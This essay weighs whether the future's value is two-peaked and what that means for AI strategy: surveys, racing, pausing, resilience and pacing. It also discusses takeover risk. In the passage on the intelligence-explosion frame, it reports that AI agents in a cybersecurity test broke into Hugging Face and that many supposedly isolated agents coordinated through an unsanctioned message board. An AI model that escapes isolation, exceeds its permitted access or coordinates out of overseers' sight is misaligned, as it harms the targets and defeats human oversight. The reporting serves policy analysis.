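An argument that the value of the future is two-peaked has to be about the things that future people or AIs would probably choose to make. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't support it. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors makes working cars because it chooses what to build.

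The evidence on whether some human experiences are vastly better than others is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. If five seconds were worth ten years, each second would be worth about 60 million ordinary seconds. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so huge increases in the stimulus produce modest increases in sensation.

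People's choices about gambles also count against the idea. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, guaranteed, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Anyone who prefers the guarantee is treating the best possible experience as less than a thousand times as good as the best they have had. But we may be unable to imagine how good that experience would be. It makes evolutionary sense that we can feel terrible pain but not equally intense joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute and can never gain as much that quickly. A mind designed for joy might feel pleasure as intense as our worst pain.

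Forethought is agnostic about whether the best is so extreme. That seems right, because there is hardly any evidence about artificial minds, whose possible experiences matter most here.

### Divided futures

Forethought's strongest objection applies even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else. If a share *s* of all resources goes to valorium and the rest goes to things a thousandth as good, the future's score is 100 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000). That is 0.1 if *s* is zero, about 10 if *s* is 10%, and about 50 if *s* is half. The score is roughly proportional to the share, and valorium's high value doesn't mean the share must be all or nothing. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and one person might divide a fortune between pleasure, good works and a misguided cause.

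People could also change the share, for example by giving groups with better values slightly more influence when space settlement begins. This would improve the future without averting a catastrophe, which is impossible if Dichotomy is true.

The objection is weaker if one power takes everything. Bostrom's singleton would have no rivals to divide the stars with, and the argument for an extreme future predicts something like a singleton. A single ruler could still split its own budget, but only if it had mixed goals. Suppose there is a 45% chance of a ruler devoted entirely to the good, a 45% chance of one with worthless goals, and a 10% chance of some division. Dichotomy in its strict form would be doubtful, but most of the probability would still be in two clusters. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with doubts about whether anyone could seize overwhelming power.

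Dividing the universe among groups also matters less if value is bounded, since even a small share could produce nearly all the value possible. Forethought concedes this but points out that the other groups might produce terrible things, which could reduce the total to almost any level.

### Uncertainty about the whole question

Forethought's other general argument is that we don't know which of these views is right, and averaging over them fills in the middle. Suppose you give even odds to two views, one on which the future scores either 0 or 100, and one on which every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. There is then a 40% chance of a score between 10 and 90, so much of the probability lies well away from the two extremes.

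But this assumes that 100 means the same on both views, and Forethought admits that the simple argument is "too quick". If the best future were a thousand times better on the first view than on the second, the second view's scores would all fall between 0 and 0.1 on the common scale. Even someone only half convinced of the two-peaked view would then get two peaks again, with a 75% chance of a score near zero and a 25% chance of 100.

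Whether the value of the future is two-peaked depends on how we compare value across moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on a method. If we assume that every theory has equally high stakes, intermediate values remain likely. If we assume that every theory gives the same value to some everyday event, such as stubbing a toe, the theory whose best outcome is most extreme has higher stakes.

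Forethought replies that this second method lets extreme, unlikely theories dominate. Suppose you give a 10% chance to a theory on which the best is a thousand times better than the rest, 1% to one on which it is 100,000 times better, and 0.1% to one on which it is ten million times better. Multiplying chances by stakes gives 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so the theory you believe least gets the most weight, and there is always a more extreme one to consider.

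This is a good reason to distrust the method, but people who care about the far future because of its enormous scale can't easily appeal to it. Their concern also depends on multiplying small changes in probability by huge stakes, so they need some other reason to reject the method here.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers could believe in two peaks whether or not Dichotomy is true. The best data come from a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes how it asked people who had published at leading AI venues to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the 2,704 responses:

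| Long-run impact | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, with people flourishing far more | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Disastrous, with extinction as the example | 5% | 9% |

The averages have one peak, at "good overall", and the three middle classes receive 68% of the probability. Some individual forecasts could still have two peaks, but at most about 40% of respondents could have put 80% or more of their probability on the two extremes. If more had done so, the extremes would have averaged more than the 32% they received. Some of those respondents would also have been optimists with nearly all their probability on the good end.

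About 64% of respondents gave at least some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Among those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. These answers describe a wide spread of probability with fairly heavy ends, rather than two peaks with a gap between them.

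Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023), responded that it makes little sense to expect a neutral or middling outcome from machines that outdo people at everything. He may be right that some respondents hadn't pictured such machines. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and changes in wording greatly shifted answers to other questions. Experts in AI are also not experts in the far future. The labels are also a problem, because "extremely good" required only something like rapid growth in flourishing, which a utilitarian considering 10²² star systems would score at practically zero.

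The surveys don't show opinion moving steadily towards two peaks. Respondents to the 2013 survey that Wait But Why cited gave good outcomes 52%, the same as in 2023. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the average respondent gave 18% to a neutral outcome and 7% to an extremely bad one, and 11% of respondents gave no probability to anything neutral or bad. The average for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

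AI researchers may have become more worried since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. The questions differ, though, and someone who expects a middling outcome can still want a slowdown because of a 10% risk of disaster.

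The most recent forecasts of AI's overall impact also have a single peak. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a ten-point scale of how much technologies have mattered to society. In April and May, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century. They gave 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans, leaving 30% for all levels below electricity. The average expected level had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

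This scale measures how large the impact is, not whether it is good, so a forecaster who expected either utopia or extinction would put all their probability at the top. Few forecasters did this. But the typical expert did not expect AGI until around 2050, so most of these forecasts for 2040 describe a world without it. The survey also closed before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of the summer and autumn. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a later round from the institute, found that even if AI advances rapidly, experts expect a mixed outcome in which people live longer and grow richer but no happier.

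The answers also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, half of whom expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, about twice the proportion in Grace's survey. Their median forecasts for several AI benchmarks were close to correct, though they underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, guessing $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They were well informed about AI, but predicting a benchmark a year ahead does little to prepare someone to predict the long-run value of civilisation.

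### A forecast with a hump in the middle

In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, the blogger Lovre argues for a single broad peak. Lovre contrasts this with a simplified story in which a powerful AI either kills everyone or, if its makers have managed to give it the right goals, creates something close to utopia. Lovre expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise among many parties, including individual people.

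Lovre expects weaker AIs to change the world, and on balance make it more resilient, long before any AI can develop the nanotechnology that many disaster stories rely on. A small example from 2026 supports this. Companies used AI to find cryptographic weaknesses and began repairs before anyone is known to have exploited them. Lovre also expects AI to be uneven, with superhuman mathematicians and scientists that are ordinary in other ways. That fits 2026 well, though unevenness might only delay a system that is superhuman at everything.

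Lovre also expects trade with AIs to be easier than many people suppose, which is a weaker reason, given how little Ricardo's result guarantees.

The most interesting reason is that people may not ask AI for much. Lovre thinks it fairly likely that getting AI to do what its makers want will be easy, but doubts that humanity would then aim very high. One ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and pursue that. Most governments and companies would probably ask for something more modest, such as cures, profits and security. A superintelligence that delivered these might leave people comfortable and still arguing, in a world far short of its potential. Lovre would place that world near the middle, the bounded scoring in the table would put it near the top, and a strict utilitarian would rank it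 barely above extinction.

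## How do two-peaked forecasts distort strategy?

Two people who agree on how likely catastrophe is can still disagree about what to do if one expects the remaining futures to be excellent and the other expects them to be middling. The reason a forecast has two peaks also matters for strategy.

A forecast can have two peaks because something in the world drives outcomes apart, as a ball on a ridge rolls into one valley or the other and doesn't stop halfway. In the argument for an extreme future, the ridge is the moment when someone or something gains overwhelming power. A forecast can also have two peaks because the forecaster can't choose between two theories, each of which predicts a single outcome. Someone who gives even odds to growth of 3% and growth of 30% has a two-peaked forecast with nothing near 13%, the rate that Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation reaches in 2040. That gap comes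 from the forecaster's indecision and, unlike a ridge, is no evidence that 13% is out of reach.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a related distinction between uncertainty that research can resolve and uncertainty about future events. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the matter. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% can't settle it that way, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of an AI disastrously defying its makers is like the asteroid risk, since research might show that the true risk is zero.

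Research can remove one peak from a forecast if the two peaks come from rival theories. If they come from a ridge, where a small difference can send the world towards either outcome, research can at best show where the ridge is, and a small push near the top may matter more than anything people do later.

The two theories are hard to combine into a moderate one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their AI as Normal Technology guide that their account and *AI 2027* rest on such different ideas of how technology affects society that a mixture may contradict itself. If they are wrong, they expect to be "wrong wholesale". Anyone who takes both accounts seriously may therefore end up with a two-peaked forecast that gives little probability to outcomes in between.

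### Reducing the risk or improving the middle

Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, a middling future 0.4 and an excellent one 1, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Policy A, perhaps better protection against the theft of dangerous models, cuts the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points and raises the chances of the other two futures in proportion to their probabilities. The average future without a catastrophe is worth (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1)/0.8 = 0.625, so the policy adds 0.02 × 0.625 = 0.0125 to the expected value.

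Policy B, perhaps a fairer division of AI's profits, doesn't change the probabilities but raises the value of a middling future from 0.4 to 0.45. This adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the expected value, twice as much as Policy A. The table shows what happens when probability moves from the middling future to the best one.

| Catastrophe / middling / excellent | Gain from Policy A | Gain from Policy B |
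|---|---|---|
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.0155 | 0.0150 |
| 20% / 10% / 70% | 0.0185 | 0.0050 |

Policy A is better when the middle has less than about 31% of the probability. Someone who believes the forecast in the last row when the one in the first row is true will choose Policy A and lose 0.0125 relative to the better policy. The opposite mistake loses 0.0135, so neither forecast is safe to assume.

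### Distribution, institutions and adaptation

Bostrom once argued that, for utilitarians who care about total happiness, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". That ranking leaves little room for policies like B, several of which Forethought lists. Governments could prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, and could make treaties on space and the rights of digital beings expire unless renewed. They could also temporarily ban claims to resources in space. Bostrom's ranking covers permanent tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe, but neglects the many unfair arrangements that fall short of that.

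Kapoor and colleagues think that AI executives and some of their strongest critics both neglect institutions. The executives expect superintelligence to remove obstacles, while the critics concentrate on slowing AI down. In medicine, for example, one person predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, another replies that clinical trials take years, and the discussion stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could make trials faster, and what stops computer simulations from replacing some of them. The criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, whom they link to as an example, since his *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses trials at some length.

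Adaptation suffers when governments put most of their effort into keeping AI out of the wrong hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on advanced chips a modest measure, but point out that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The delay from these controls is useful only if hospitals, schools and power companies use it to repair their systems.

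### Racing and halting

At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes the line as the bluntest statement of the idea of an AI race. That idea depends heavily on there being no outcome between victory and defeat.

Suppose a country that proceeds carefully faces a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if none occurs, has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first. Racing raises these to 20% and 70%. Winning is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. If coming second is also worth 0, the expected value of caution is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and that of racing is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. But if the country that comes second keeps its laws, trade and army, second place might be worth 0.6. Caution is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72 and racing 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.70. Racing is the better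 choice only if second place is worth less than about 0.52.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that a race driven by the hope of an overwhelming and lasting lead would itself endanger American security.

All-or-nothing reasoning can also justify halting. If no winner could control its superintelligence, winning is worth nothing and the only good move is to stop. Someone could therefore go from wanting to race to wanting to halt just by changing their mind about whether the winner could stay in control.

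Paul Christiano, who used to argue against Yudkowsky that the transition to advanced AI would be gradual, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a pause until developers are much better at securing AI and giving it the right goals. His case doesn't need a two-peaked forecast, because anyone who thought a takeover within a year was a serious possibility would want a pause, even if they expected every other future to be middling.

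### Drastic measures for an ordinary technology

Licences for powerful AI and bans on openly released models would leave only a few companies, which governments could watch more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this might help contain a superintelligence, but argue that it would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A few companies would dominate the market, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it, as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that serious safety research needs. If somebody leaked a powerful model, the rest of society would be unprepared.

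They also have a precedent in encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

People who fear superintelligence can reply that the encryption story ended well because governments can lift a mistaken restriction, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This is a strong argument for accepting some unnecessary restrictions, but it is weaker if restrictions tend to last. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to grow, since AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses, and cite the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. Drastic measures would be easier to defend if, like the treaties on Forethought's list,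 they expired unless lawmakers renewed them.

### Expecting only ordinary futures

Forecasts can also leave out the extremes. Because Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to picture a world beyond the one they describe. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2035 or 2045 will look like, they decline to give a scenario. They do advise governments to be ready to change course, but getting ready takes time. If a defence takes five years to build and work starts only after a clear warning two years before the threat arrives, the defence will be three years late.

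In May 2026 they reported that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as requiring AI companies to be more open and protecting outside safety researchers from legal trouble.

People who expect only ordinary futures also tend to discount warnings. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said staff there and at OpenAI earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed that the belief was sincere and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) argues that the sceptics need to be "properly scared".

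How much a warning should change a sceptic's estimate of the danger depends on the estimate they started with. Suppose researchers would give such warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it weren't, because some people always worry. Someone who began by giving the danger a 10% chance should raise that to about 17%. Someone who began at 1% should go to about 1.8%, and someone who began at zero would stay there after this warning and any later one.

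Sinha counts at least one wave of alarm about AI every year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023, and thinks that fear of rogue machines and utopian hype both distort the law. Repeated warnings are easier to ignore, but a quiet 2024 or 2025 doesn't refute a warning about the end of the decade. Williams, himself sceptical on some points, says it would be wrong to dismiss these views as the work of charlatans, since pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously.

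Another version of the mistake is to treat today's institutions as fixed and make the technology fit them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong frame?

In his November 2026 essay, Smith says nearly every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether to slow it down first. He suspects this is the wrong frame.

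There is a good case for his suspicion. The sceptics he summarises include the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further gain requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which, if true, makes an explosion less likely. AI could still learn to shut down a hospital network or help design a virus, but later. The focus on an explosion can also lead people who become convinced that none is coming to decide, wrongly, that no precautions are needed.

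AI has already caused trouble. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The best reply to Smith is that faster AI progress leaves people less time to correct their mistakes. Suppose AI must double in ability four times before it becomes dangerous, and developers need three months to find and fix each serious flaw. With one doubling a year, they have time for 16 rounds of correction. If all four doublings happen within six months, they have time for two. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow, tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings*. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could pass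 two in the slow case and none in the fast one.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, so society can control the pace at that stage. This is true of most uses, but the Hugging Face incident happened while the agents were still being tested. So AI can be dangerous without an explosion, but a fast explosion would leave people much less time to learn from such incidents.

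### Resilience

Some strategies make sense whether or not AI proves ordinary. Of these, resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, has the widest support. According to RAND, it may mainly protect profits and competitive positions if things go fairly well, but may decide whether organisations or even nations survive if they go badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that they think would help in any case, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a stronger free press. They also support promoting competition, partly through openly released models, but are more cautious about this because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. *AI is not normal technology* calls their view of AI deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be right, mostly for a different reason. It argues that defenders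 must keep up with their adversaries because AI isn't normal.

American strategists have given similar advice. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six kinds of strategy and ends with several "no-regret steps". *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a newer RAND strategy called Freedom of Action, which aims to keep options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. It includes plans for responding to a crisis and ways to verify international agreements.

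Resilience could also make a race calmer, because a country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient for a similar reason, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive attack. But resilience protects best against less extreme dangers, since patched software and well-stocked hospitals would help much less against an AI that could outthink all the defenders together.

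### Finding out which view is right

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself by funding research, monitoring how people use AI, and supporting joint studies by researchers who disagree. Suppose strict control of powerful AI would do 6 units of good if AI threatened to escape control, and 4 units of harm if AI were ordinary. Control is then worthwhile only if the dangerous case has more than a 40% chance.

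A government that put the chance of danger at 40% would gain nothing on average by acting at once (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0). If a study settled the question first, the government would impose controls only when they were needed, for an average gain of 2.4, or 1.2 if the delay halved the benefit of control. At 80%, acting at once gains 4.0, while waiting for the study gains only 2.4 with the benefit halved. Research is therefore most valuable to people near the threshold, and anyone nearly sure of the danger has little reason to wait for it.

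Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because there is no record of similar past events from which to estimate the probability of AI risks. But a government only needs to judge whether the chance is well above or well below 40%. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, partly as an early warning of self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

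### Pacing

Another approach is to slow the fastest part of AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Instead, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how quickly AI could improve AI.

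Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait is useful for people who don't know which view is right, because it slows companies fairly little if progress is slow and much more if an explosion begins. If a company takes 180 days to build each model, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 40%. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make the cycle eight and a half times as long. However good its AI became, a company could complete fewer than five cycles a year with a 75-day wait, and at most about 26 with a 14-day wait. In Ord's analysis, runaway growth requires the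 time between generations to shrink towards zero, so any fixed wait would prevent it in companies that obeyed the rule.

But the wait wouldn't limit the size of each step or stop older models from helping with research. It also wouldn't apply to developers beyond the law's reach, which is one reason Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

The proposal would be milder than a ban on open models, but it is still drastic by two of Kapoor and Narayanan's tests, because it would act before any harm is proven and restrict companies that haven't caused any. It would, however, go through Congress instead of relying on emergency powers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Until a law passes, Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't bind its rivals.
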